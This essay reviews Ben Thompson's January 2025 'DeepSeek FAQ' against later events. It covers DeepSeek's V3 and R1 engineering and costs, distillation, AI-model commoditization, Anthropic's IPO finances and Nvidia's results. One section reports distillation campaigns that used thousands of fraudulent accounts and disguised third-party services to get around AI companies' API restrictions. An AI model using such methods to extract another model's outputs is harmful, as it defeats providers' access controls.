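# Ben Thompson's "DeepSeek FAQ" of January 2025 and how its forecasts turned out

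## What had DeepSeek released, and what did Thompson conclude from it?

"DeepSeek FAQ" is an article of 27 January 2025 about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, its models V3 and R1, and their consequences for the American technology industry. Its author, Ben Thompson, is a technology analyst who writes Stratechery, a subscription newsletter about technology companies' strategy. Using questions and answers, Thompson explained how DeepSeek had built its models so cheaply and forecast who would gain or lose among AI companies, the chipmaker Nvidia, the large technology companies, and the American and Chinese governments.

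Training makes a model from data, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Both take computing time on specialized chips, most of them Nvidia's. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run its trained parameters (the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts), whether or not the developer publishes the training data. DeepSeek releases its models with open weights. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before answering, which uses more computation per answer. Models read and write text in tokens, which are often parts of words.

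DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. V2 introduced much of the engineering, and V3 applied it in a model nearly three times as large. R1 is V3 with further training to make it a reasoning model, comparable with OpenAI's o1. Thompson wrote about R1 for subscribers the day after it came out. By the following Monday, DeepSeek's app had reached number one in Apple's App Store and investors were selling Nvidia's shares. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) called the selling a panic. That Monday, Gruber (2025), a blogger who records a podcast with Thompson, told bewildered readers to start with Thompson's article.

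Thompson opened the article by saying that he stood by the technical points of the earlier post but had not foreseen how the news would affect the wider debate about AI, especially about the United States and China. He compared this with a similar misjudgment in 2023, when Huawei announced the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer chip from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. The chip did not surprise him, because SMIC had produced one a year before and TSMC of Taiwan had shipped 7-nanometer chips in volume with the same older kind of equipment. But he was surprised when the Biden administration responded by greatly widening its export controls on chips, which he thought it did because people there had not understood how chipmaking works. He suspected that something similar was now happening with DeepSeek.

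### How DeepSeek made V3 cheap

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters to process each token, whereas a conventional "dense" language model uses all of them. Most of V3's layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. In total, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, puts the computation for training at about 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama 3.1 405B.

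This design has two drawbacks. The experts sit on different chips, so tokens have to travel between chips at every such layer, and if the router sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest sit idle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes remedies for both. The router adds a small bonus to each expert's score, which goes down when the expert has too much work and up when it has too little. The router also sends each token to experts on at most four servers.

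DeepSeek also cut the memory that the model needs while it generates text. A model stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them, and with long texts this store becomes very large. V2 introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's key and value into one much shorter vector. Zhao and colleagues give 70 kilobytes per token for V3 and 516 for Llama 3.1 405B. For a text of 128,000 tokens, about the longest V3 can handle, that comes to 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. This mainly helps inference, and much of what Thompson went on to forecast about cheap inference depends on it.

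DeepSeek also did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. But eight bits cover only a narrow range, and a single outlying value can spoil the accuracy of all the numbers that share its scale. So DeepSeek scaled numbers in small groups and added up the intermediate results at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run's.

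### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. The H800 is of the same generation as the H100, Nvidia's chip for customers elsewhere; Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links between chips, to comply with US export controls. DeepSeek reported 2.664 million chip-hours for the main training run, 119,000 for extending the length of text that V3 can handle and 5,000 for the final tuning. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

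2,788,000 hours × $2 = $5,576,000

Many people did not believe it. Thompson replied that the burden of proof was on the doubters and gave the ingredients of a check, though he left the sum to the reader. He put the work at 333.3 billion operations per token, the training data at 14.8 trillion tokens, and the cluster's top speed at 3.97 billion billion operations a second:

333.3 billion × 14.8 trillion = 4.93 × 10²⁴ operations

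4.93 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3.97 × 10¹⁸ per second = 1.24 million seconds, or about 14 days

The main run actually took 2.664 million chip-hours on 2,048 chips, or about 54 days. DeepSeek therefore needed only about 27% of its chips' theoretical maximum speed, which is quite believable. Thompson's figure per token is, if anything, too high, because it amounts to nine operations per active parameter and the usual rule of thumb is six. With Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion operations per token, the full-speed time drops to 11 days and the required rate to 20%. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, made a similar calculation, arrived at about 23%, and found no evidence of underreporting. Its analyst was, if anything, puzzled that the run had cost so much.

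The gap between 14 and 54 days probably comes mostly from communication between chips. According to DeepSeek, V3's chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing if its engineers had not found ways to do both at once, and even then they had to use 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to handle the traffic. The gap therefore looks more like the overhead of training this kind of model than a sign that DeepSeek had computing power to spare, as Thompson concluded.

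The $5.576 million total covers one successful training run. DeepSeek excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also omits salaries, the chips that serve users and the work that turned V3 into R1, and it is based on the price of renting chips rather than the cost of owning a cluster. In *DeepSeek Debates*, the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis believed that DeepSeek and its sister trading firm, High-Flyer, shared around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and they put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion. Thompson acknowledged the total's limits, writing that nobody could replicate "DeepSeek the company" for $5.576 million.

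### R1-Zero and R1

DeepSeek built two reasoning models from V3, and Thompson thought R1-Zero, the experimental one, was more important. Until then, developers had relied heavily on reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers more like the ones they prefer. R1-Zero learned to reason without human judges or human examples.

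In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company sets out the procedure. The model attempted each problem in mathematics, coding or logic 16 times, and a program gave every attempt two rewards. One was for accuracy: the final answer had to be correct, or the code had to pass its tests. The other was for format: the reasoning had to stand between set markers, ahead of the answer. Training then reinforced the attempts that had done better than the rest of their group, in proportion to

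advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and that all 16 have the proper format. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, and the steps in between are not graded. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training reinforces each right attempt more strongly when right answers are rarer.

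During training, R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the version of the paper that Thompson quoted. (A later version gives 77.9%, apparently after a longer run.) The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to stop, recheck its work and start again. Thompson concluded that with enough computation and data a model could teach itself to reason.

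But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand readable examples, repeated the reinforcement learning, retrained on about 800,000 selected samples and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, against 79.2% for o1. Epoch AI counted o1 ahead on six of the 11 tests for which DeepSeek gave results for both models. Thompson judged that R1 had caught up with o1 but did not lead the field, since OpenAI had already demonstrated the stronger o3.

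The cost of this stage came out only later. The revised paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), lists 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same $2 an hour. The figure drew attention when Nature published the paper in September 2025. Adding it to V3's cost gives a total of $5.87 million. The stage cost less than the $1 million Epoch AI had guessed in early 2025, so Thompson's view that training was cheap held up.

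### Errors of fact

Some of the technical detail in the article is wrong or imprecise, and in one case this affects the argument. Thompson wrote that H800s have "much more constrained memory bandwidth" than H100s and that a huge number of DeepSeek's innovations were ways around this limit. Memory bandwidth normally means the speed at which a chip reads its own memory. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nvidia instead reduced the speed of the link between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, and the chip's performance in a kind of high-precision arithmetic that matters little for AI. SemiAnalysis likewise describes the H800 as having the same computing power as the H100 but lower network bandwidth. Elsewhere Thompson wrote of "interchip memory bandwidth", so he seems to have meant the right limit but used the wrong name for it.

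The name overstates how much the export controls shaped DeepSeek's design. DeepSeek did limit each token to four servers and assign 20 processing units to traffic because of slow links. But compressed attention and 8-bit arithmetic save memory and computation on any chip, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to want them on H100s too. Thompson's statement that all of DeepSeek's design decisions make sense only on an H800 is therefore too strong. His guess that DeepSeek would have built a larger cluster if it could is better supported. Zhao and colleagues describe a network design with room for 16,384 chips, of which DeepSeek installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints".

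Thompson also dated V2 to "last January", meaning January 2024, but *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on building variants of DeepSeek's models, dates it to May 2024. The later date puts seven months between V2 and V3 instead of eleven, so DeepSeek was moving faster than Thompson implied.

Thompson wrote that assigning processing units to communication as DeepSeek did is "impossible to do in CUDA", Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, so the engineers had to drop down to PTX, a lower-level instruction set. That is defensible if CUDA means only the programming language, and ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* has a similar phrase, "a layer below CUDA". But PTX is itself part of Nvidia's platform, so DeepSeek was still using Nvidia's software. Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA programs into PTX, and programmers can write PTX inside them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* makes a narrower claim than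 Thompson's, that the company's custom PTX instructions keep communication from interfering with computation on the same chip.

### The argument

Thompson's forecasts form a single argument. A company outside the leading American laboratories had matched o1 cheaply and released the weights, so anyone could run a reasoning model without paying OpenAI. Thompson had no proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, meaning trained its own on their outputs, but he thought it would be odd if it hadn't. If distillation is common and hard to stop, the leading laboratories pay for each advance and everyone else can copy it for little money. Models then become interchangeable, and competition lowers their price. In Stratechery, Thompson used this argument to explain why Microsoft was distancing itself from OpenAI. He argued that Microsoft had little wish to fund $100 billion data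 centers for models that would become commodities long before the buildings had depreciated.

Thompson thought cheap models would favor companies that already had products and distribution. He called Meta the biggest winner, because AI could help every part of its business and the cost of inference was an obstacle. Amazon could serve good open models without having made one. Microsoft would either spend less on data centers or see far more use of them, and Apple's computers had enough shared memory to run models locally. Google was in a worse position, because nearly free inference might lead to products that compete with search. The most exposed companies were those that sold access to their models through an API, which lets other companies' software call a model. Thompson called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend", while OpenAI also had a consumer business in ChatGPT.

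The effect on Nvidia is less clear. Thompson saw two defenses for the company, CUDA and its lead in joining many chips into one large machine, but he thought DeepSeek had shown that careful optimization was an alternative to buying more of Nvidia's best chips. He also granted that DeepSeek's methods might achieve more on better chips, that reasoning models use more computation, and that lower prices might raise total consumption (the Jevons paradox). The outcome depends on whether use grows faster than the computation needed for each use falls, and Thompson estimated neither. He concluded that Nvidia would survive but that the most optimistic case for its growth was now in serious doubt.

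Thompson believed that the export controls, which he called the chip ban, had driven DeepSeek to become more efficient. Finally, he argued that the United States could either extend the controls or cut regulation and compete, and he urged it to compete.

Thompson also thought AI was close to human-level general intelligence, and that investors might be right to expect real returns from being first to a takeoff, the point at which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. If so, the leading model is not a commodity, and $100 billion may be a reasonable price for it. He mentioned this as OpenAI's bet but did not reconcile it with the rest of the article.

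Thompson attached no probabilities to these claims and gave only vague time frames. He doubted Nvidia's growth "at least in the near term", and expected the large technology companies to gain and usage to grow "in the long run". He thought export controls might help in the short term but would create competitors in the long run, and that China's gains would become apparent "over time". Two years of contrary evidence can refute the near-term doubt about Nvidia, but can only count against the long-run forecasts.

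## Did AI models become cheap and interchangeable?

Thompson's main economic forecast was commoditization: distillation would make models interchangeable, and competition would then push their price towards cost.

### How distillation works, and who did it

To distill a model through an API, a developer sends the stronger model (the teacher) many prompts, saves the answers, throws out the bad ones and trains its own model (the student) to predict the rest token by token. A company that distills its own model can also record the probability the teacher gave to every alternative token. Outsiders see only the finished text, so Thompson called distilling through an API "somewhat more unwieldy".

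Distillation works well. In the original R1 paper, DeepSeek tried two ways of teaching a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba to reason. Reinforcement learning like R1-Zero's brought it to 47.0% on the 2024 AIME. Training on about 800,000 of the samples prepared for R1 brought it to 72.6%, close to R1's 79.8%. Distillation was thus far more effective than reinforcement learning for a small model, which supports Thompson's point about free-riding. But the distilled model still scored below R1, and a laboratory that only distilled would probably stay behind the developers of the models it learned from.

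The evidence that DeepSeek distilled American models to make R1 is thin. In fall 2024 Microsoft's security team noticed accounts, possibly linked to DeepSeek, drawing large amounts of data from OpenAI's API. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked them, according to press reports summarized in *AI-assisted annotations*, a set of online notes. When Nature reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although V3's training data came from the web and so included some text that such models had produced. DeepSeek had a motive to deny distillation, but R1-Zero learned to reason without anyone's examples, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, which left less to copy. Thompson's remark that it "would be odd" if DeepSeek had not distilled GPT-4o or Claude remains a fair guess about V3 but explains much less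 about R1.

There is more evidence of distillation for DeepSeek's later models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to distill its models, and that DeepSeek employees had used disguised third-party services to get around its restrictions. The same month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek accounted for just over 150,000 of those exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of samples it used to retrain R1. That many exchanges could have helped with one stage of a model's training but could hardly have supplied most of its ability. Both accusers compete with DeepSeek, and the figures come from Anthropic's own investigation.

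Thompson also wrote that the only way to stop distillation was to cut off access. He overlooked that OpenAI had protected the most valuable part of o1's output, its reasoning, by hiding it. But he was right that outsiders are hard to keep out, as the 24,000 accounts suggest.

### Prices fell and open models stayed close

If models were becoming interchangeable, the price of any fixed level of ability should fall, open-weight models should trail the best closed ones only slightly, and companies that sell models should earn little more than their computing costs. The first two can happen without the third, because customers may keep paying high prices for the newest models even when last year's level of ability is nearly free. A laboratory would then earn its profit in the months before its rivals catch up.

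Prices did fall. R1 was about 27 times cheaper than o1 when it came out, according to Lovely's *DeepSeek Made it Even Harder for US AI Companies*. Like Thompson, Lovely expected this to hurt American laboratories' margins. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price of reaching a given test score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score, though most of the data came from before R1. Thompson was right that prices would fall, but they had already been falling for years, and DeepSeek continued that trend.

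Open-weight models also stayed close to the best closed models, with an average lag of about three months according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. A developer keeps little control over a model once its weights are public, as DeepSeek's own business shows. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* found that use of R1 and V3 on other companies' servers had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release, while the share of its models' tokens that DeepSeek itself processed fell every month. The product was a commodity in this case, because every host served the same weights and customers chose among hosts.

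### Anthropic, the "biggest loser"

On the third measure, the results contradicted Thompson's forecast. He had called Anthropic "probably the biggest loser of the weekend" because it depended on its API and Claude had few users among the general public. He added that the large margins OpenAI and Anthropic earned on inference were "going away". If he had been right, Anthropic's revenue should have stalled or barely exceeded its computing costs.

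Anthropic published its accounts for the first time in October 2026, in the prospectus for its initial public offering (IPO). Revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, against $1.16 billion a year earlier, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reported. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing:

($11.6 billion − $5.6 billion) ÷ $11.6 billion = 52%

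Anthropic kept 52 cents of every dollar of revenue after paying for computing. If part of the computing bill was for training, the margin on inference alone was larger. At the end of 2025 Anthropic was earning less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, so its margin grew during the period when Thompson expected it to shrink.

The table combines the half-year results from *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) with later results from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The first-quarter revenue and operating result are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures. The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

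| 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | −$1.67 billion | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | +$0.97 billion | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | −$0.57 billion | 15% |

Anthropic made this money from businesses, so Claude's poor performance in the App Store mattered much less than Thompson thought. By the time of the filing, 11,900 customers were each spending more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025.

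Anthropic's third-quarter results give Thompson's forecast some support. Quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and Anthropic disclosed that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is real price pressure, but it amounts to about 3.5% of the third quarter's sales. The company blamed its operating loss mainly on the high cost of computing capacity that it had rented at short notice. The quarter also included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

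Observers disagree about why growth slowed. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, pointed to competition from OpenAI and from cheaper models, many of them Chinese. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Claude had gone through a poor stretch compared with its rivals. Some customers probably left for cheaper models and others for better ones. Only the first group was treating models as commodities, and the published accounts do not separate the two.

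Anthropic's fixed costs could still hurt it. It has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing. About $70 billion of that, roughly a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, falls due before September 2027. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments that the total leaves out. Tully counted $630 billion in the main infrastructure contracts and found that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of it. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time. The five largest bring in about a quarter of revenue, and nearly half of all sales go through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing products. If prices fell to cost, Anthropic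 would quickly be in serious trouble.

Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic had expected to sell them at $70 to $78, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It set the price at $83, which valued the company at more than $1.4 trillion, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed just above $97 on their first day, 19 November, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). Five days later they dropped below $83, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). On 4 December they rose 11% to close at $91.88, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading*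 (2026). These swings reveal little about commoditization, but a "biggest loser" would be unlikely to complete the largest share sale in history 22 months later.

Thompson may have meant "of the weekend" as a remark about the news. But his reasons concerned Anthropic's business, which did the opposite of what they implied.

### OpenAI's subscriptions and advertising

Thompson was more hopeful about OpenAI. He thought ChatGPT could support a lasting consumer business through subscriptions and advertising even if its models were commodities. He has been fairly accurate about the consumer business, since ChatGPT has long brought in more of OpenAI's revenue than its API has. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026.

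But the business did not cover its costs. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing. Anthropic had more revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than OpenAI had in all of 2025. OpenAI has since turned towards business customers as well, and it has filed confidentially for an IPO that is likely in 2027. Thompson identified a real source of revenue, but it is too early to call it sustainable, and he ranked the two companies' prospects the wrong way round.

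### The argument that commoditization is still coming

The best defense of Thompson comes from Narayanan and Kapur's 2026 essay *Up the Stack*. They argue that AI companies' financial accounts, good or bad, reflect a transition, and that once the industry matures, competition will push the price of inference towards the cost of producing it.

They start from a result in economics called the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two companies sell identical tokens, which cost each of them $1 per million to produce. If one charges $3, the other can charge $2.90 and take every customer. The first then cuts its price to $2.80, and so on until the price reaches $1. At that price, each company covers its computing costs but recovers none of what it spent on training.

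Most industries avoid this because their products differ or because switching suppliers is inconvenient. Narayanan and Kapur argue that inference has few such protections. Several companies offer models that perform similarly, and hundreds of public benchmarks make the similarity easy to see. The labs' costs are similar because knowledge spreads quickly. A data center can serve customers almost anywhere, so there are no local monopolies like the railroads had. Cheaper models just behind the frontier make it hard for the leaders to keep prices high together, and software that routes requests to any provider makes switching easy.

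Nor do they think volume can make up for thin margins. They take the $4 trillion to $8 trillion that forecasters expect companies to invest in AI infrastructure by the early 2030s, and assume a net margin of 5% and five years to earn the money back. For the lower figure:

($4 trillion ÷ 5 years) ÷ 0.05 = $16 trillion of revenue a year

The higher figure requires $32 trillion, about a quarter of the world's current output.

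Their historical comparison supports the same conclusion. Railroads, electricity, telecommunications and aviation created enormous value, but most of it went to people outside those industries. Of the six industries they studied, only cloud computing and chip manufacturing were partial exceptions. Cloud customers found it costly to leave, and TSMC came close to a monopoly on the most advanced chips. Their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar objects that regulation kept railroads and utilities from profiting, in which case the precedents are weaker evidence about AI.

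Similarity between models currently looks like the weakest of the theory's conditions. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Customers evidently care about having the latest model, so a lead of a few months is worth a lot of money. But the figure also suggests that customers switch easily to newer models, as Narayanan and Kapur would expect. They accept that the laboratories are on an "upgrade treadmill" and expect prices to approach cost only when it slows.

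They also mention SemiAnalysis's objection that a shortage of computing power will keep margins high, but they regard the shortage as temporary. Anthropic's third quarter suggests a further problem with the objection. The shortage raised the company's own costs, so some of the profit from scarcity goes to whoever owns the chips.

Narayanan and Kapur think the laboratories may survive, and expect them to sell products built on top of their models, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, or AI agents that work inside a company's other software. A customer can replace a model in an afternoon, but would find it much harder to give up an agent that has accumulated the company's documents, habits and procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic will have to compete for this business with Microsoft and Google, which already have the customers. Thompson recognized this option for OpenAI, but he mistakenly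 treated Anthropic as a company that could only ever sell access to a model. In early 2026 the API did still bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and that revenue was growing fast.

If the forecast comes true only when progress slows, at some unknown date, it is hard to refute and not much use to an investor. But Thompson did give a rough deadline, since he expected models to become commodities "long before" a $100 billion data center had depreciated. Companies usually write off servers over five or six years, so on that reading the deadline is about 2030.

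Thompson seems to have changed his emphasis. In the week of the article, Stratechery's *The World Discovers DeepSeek* summarized Microsoft's and Meta's earnings as a matter of keeping their options open "as models become a commodity", and a follow-up considered AI with no marginal cost. One of the later summaries on Stratechery's *Anthropic* page describes Microsoft as trying to turn models into commodities but running into Anthropic's "point of integration". This means roughly that Anthropic had joined its model and its product so well that Microsoft built a new bundle on top of them. That fits Narayanan and Kapur's argument and is hard to reconcile with the verdict of January 2025.

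### If AGI is close, does being first pay?

In the same article, Thompson wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed close, which he thought explained SoftBank's willingness to fund OpenAI. That view is hard to reconcile with commoditization, which requires followers to keep catching up, because a takeoff would let the leader pull away.

Progress since then has been fast. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR put this length at about an hour in March 2025 and at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, with a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model three months behind the leader manages tasks only about 56% as long,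 and one six months behind only about 31%. Followers can therefore stay a constant few months behind and still be too much less capable to be interchangeable with the leader, which may be why Anthropic's margins rose even though open models stayed close.

None of this is a takeoff. At least three American companies remain near the front, and Narayanan and Kapur consider it highly implausible that one of them will leave the rest behind by having its AI improve itself. Anthropic's plans depend on a view closer to the opposite. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. With $895.4 billion of commitments, Anthropic is making a much larger version of the bet that Thompson thought Microsoft was wise to avoid.

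## What happened to Nvidia and the large technology companies?

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January 2025, from $142.62 to $118.42. The fall erased about $589 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss on record. Investors feared that if DeepSeek could match o1 with about 2,000 restricted chips, other companies would need fewer of Nvidia's best ones.

Thompson thought the fear was partly justified. CUDA programs run only on Nvidia's chips, and no rival could link as many chips together, so American laboratories had found it easier to buy more from Nvidia than to optimize. DeepSeek had shown that optimizing worked. Thompson granted that better chips, wider use and reasoning models might all keep demand high, but he still saw "significant doubt" about the most optimistic story of Nvidia's growth, "at least in the near term".

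He did not say what that story was. But if efficient models were reducing the need for chips, Nvidia's growth should have dropped well below its earlier pace within a year or two, and its profit margin should have shrunk as customers found alternatives.

### Nvidia's revenue almost tripled

Nvidia ended a financial quarter on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash. The table compares that quarter, as Nvidia (2025) reported it, with later quarters from Nvidia's results for October 2026 and for the quarter before that.

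| Quarter ending | Revenue | Data center revenue | Gross margin | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $39.3 billion | $35.6 billion | 73.0% | $22.1 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion | 73.4% | $31.9 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | $89.0 billion | 75.0% | $59.7 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion | 74.8% | $65.3 billion |

Nvidia's revenue grew by an average of 16.7% a quarter over these seven quarters, slightly faster than the 15.5% a quarter in the year before the crash. The company now takes in almost as much in three months as it did in the whole financial year that ended in January 2025 ($130.5 billion). Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, rose a little.

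Nvidia's growth was slower only in the first six months after the crash, when revenue rose by 19%, partly because the company lost sales in China. That figure is based on revenue of about $46.7 billion in the second of those quarters, calculated from the 22% growth that Nvidia (2025) reported for the following quarter, which ended in October 2025. Thompson's doubt has slight support if "near term" means half a year, but none over any longer period.

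Falling demand for chips did not cause the slowdown. Investors had been "skittish" about spending on AI, as Constellation Research put it, but Nvidia's first results after the crash beat Wall Street's forecast by more than $1 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, credited reasoning models, which improve when they have more computation for "long thinking". Huang has an interest in this explanation because he sells the chips, but Thompson came to a similar view. A later summary in Stratechery describes Nvidia's earnings as limited by supply, and even more so because of reasoning models. Thompson had made the point in January 2025 that reasoning models need more computation, but he gave it too little weight.

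### The share price is a different matter

Nvidia's shares had almost recovered by late February 2025, fell again in April when tariffs brought down the whole market, and passed their pre-crash price in June. The company's market value reached $5 trillion that October. FinancialContent's *Why Nvidia (NVDA) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026) gives a share price of $230.48 on 8 October 2026, which is 62% above the pre-crash price.

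Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after revelations about extramarital relationships, one of them with a businesswoman alleged to have had ties to Chinese intelligence. By 20 November Nvidia was worth roughly $3 trillion. Hong (2026) reported in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that the board reinstated him on 23 November and that the shares rose 31% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value. These swings followed Huang's departure and return, so they do not test Thompson's forecast.

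The fall of 4 December is harder to classify. Nvidia missed the deadline for its quarterly filing and disclosed a material weakness in its financial controls, which it blamed on senior management's conduct. It said the weakness had not caused errors in its past accounts, according to *集体大跳水！英伟达，突发公告！* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. But investors also learned that day that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, which bears on demand for chips. AMD and Broadcom, which compete with Nvidia or help others do so, fell about 8% each too (Deutscher, *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, 2026). Investors who expected rivals to take Nvidia's customers would have had little reason to sell those shares. Luke Lango, an analyst quoted in Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*, thought demand was probably shifting between AI companies rather than collapsing.

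Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that Nvidia closed down 7.81%. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻's *英伟达股价跌幅超过9%* (2026) had reported the shares down 9.14% at $136.81 earlier that day. These figures imply a close of about $139. Someone who bought Nvidia just before the DeepSeek crash would have had a small loss 22 months later, even though the company's profit had tripled.

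The scandal explains only part of this. Dividing the share price by four times the latest reported quarterly earnings per share gives a rough measure of how much investors pay for a dollar of annual profit:

24 January 2025: $142.62 ÷ (4 × $0.78) = 46

8 October 2026: $230.48 ÷ (4 × $2.46) = 23

4 December 2026: $139 ÷ (4 × $2.70) = 13

The figure had halved before anyone knew of Huang's troubles. Some decline is normal as a company grows, because nobody expects a company with $400 billion of annual sales to keep doubling. But investors also seem to doubt that the boom will last. Thompson was wrong about Nvidia's sales, but he was closer to right when he wrote that its stock faced much more uncertainty than its price reflected.

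### Did cheaper AI create its own demand?

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because people found many new uses for cheap steam power. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, in a post as investors grew alarmed. Thompson quoted the post and predicted that the paradox would "rule the day in the long run".

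Whether it does depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose customers buy 1 trillion tokens at $10 per million, for $10 million in all, and the price then falls by 90%:

5 trillion tokens × $1 per million = $5 million

10 trillion tokens × $1 per million = $10 million

20 trillion tokens × $1 per million = $20 million

After a tenfold price cut, spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists measure how strongly use responds to price as an elasticity, ε. If ε is constant, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10^ε and spending by 10^(ε − 1), so spending roughly doubles if ε is 1.3 and halves if it is 0.7. Likewise, if each token needs a tenth of the computation, demand for computation, and so for chips, rises only if people use more than ten times as many tokens.

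Use has grown that fast in places. Google told developers in May 2025 that its products and API were processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier, a roughly fiftyfold rise. But most of that year came before R1's release, and the total included the AI summaries in Google's search results, which users don't request or pay for.

Nvidia's revenue does not prove the Jevons paradox either. In Jevons's argument, people use more of something because it has become cheaper. Nvidia's customers were also buying computation for purposes that hardly existed in 2024. If a plain answer takes 500 tokens and a reasoned one takes 10,000, use grows twentyfold even if people ask the same number of questions. An AI agent that calls a model 50 times to finish one task also increases use. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names agents as a source of growth. The laboratories also bought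 chips for larger training runs, which have little to do with the price of inference.

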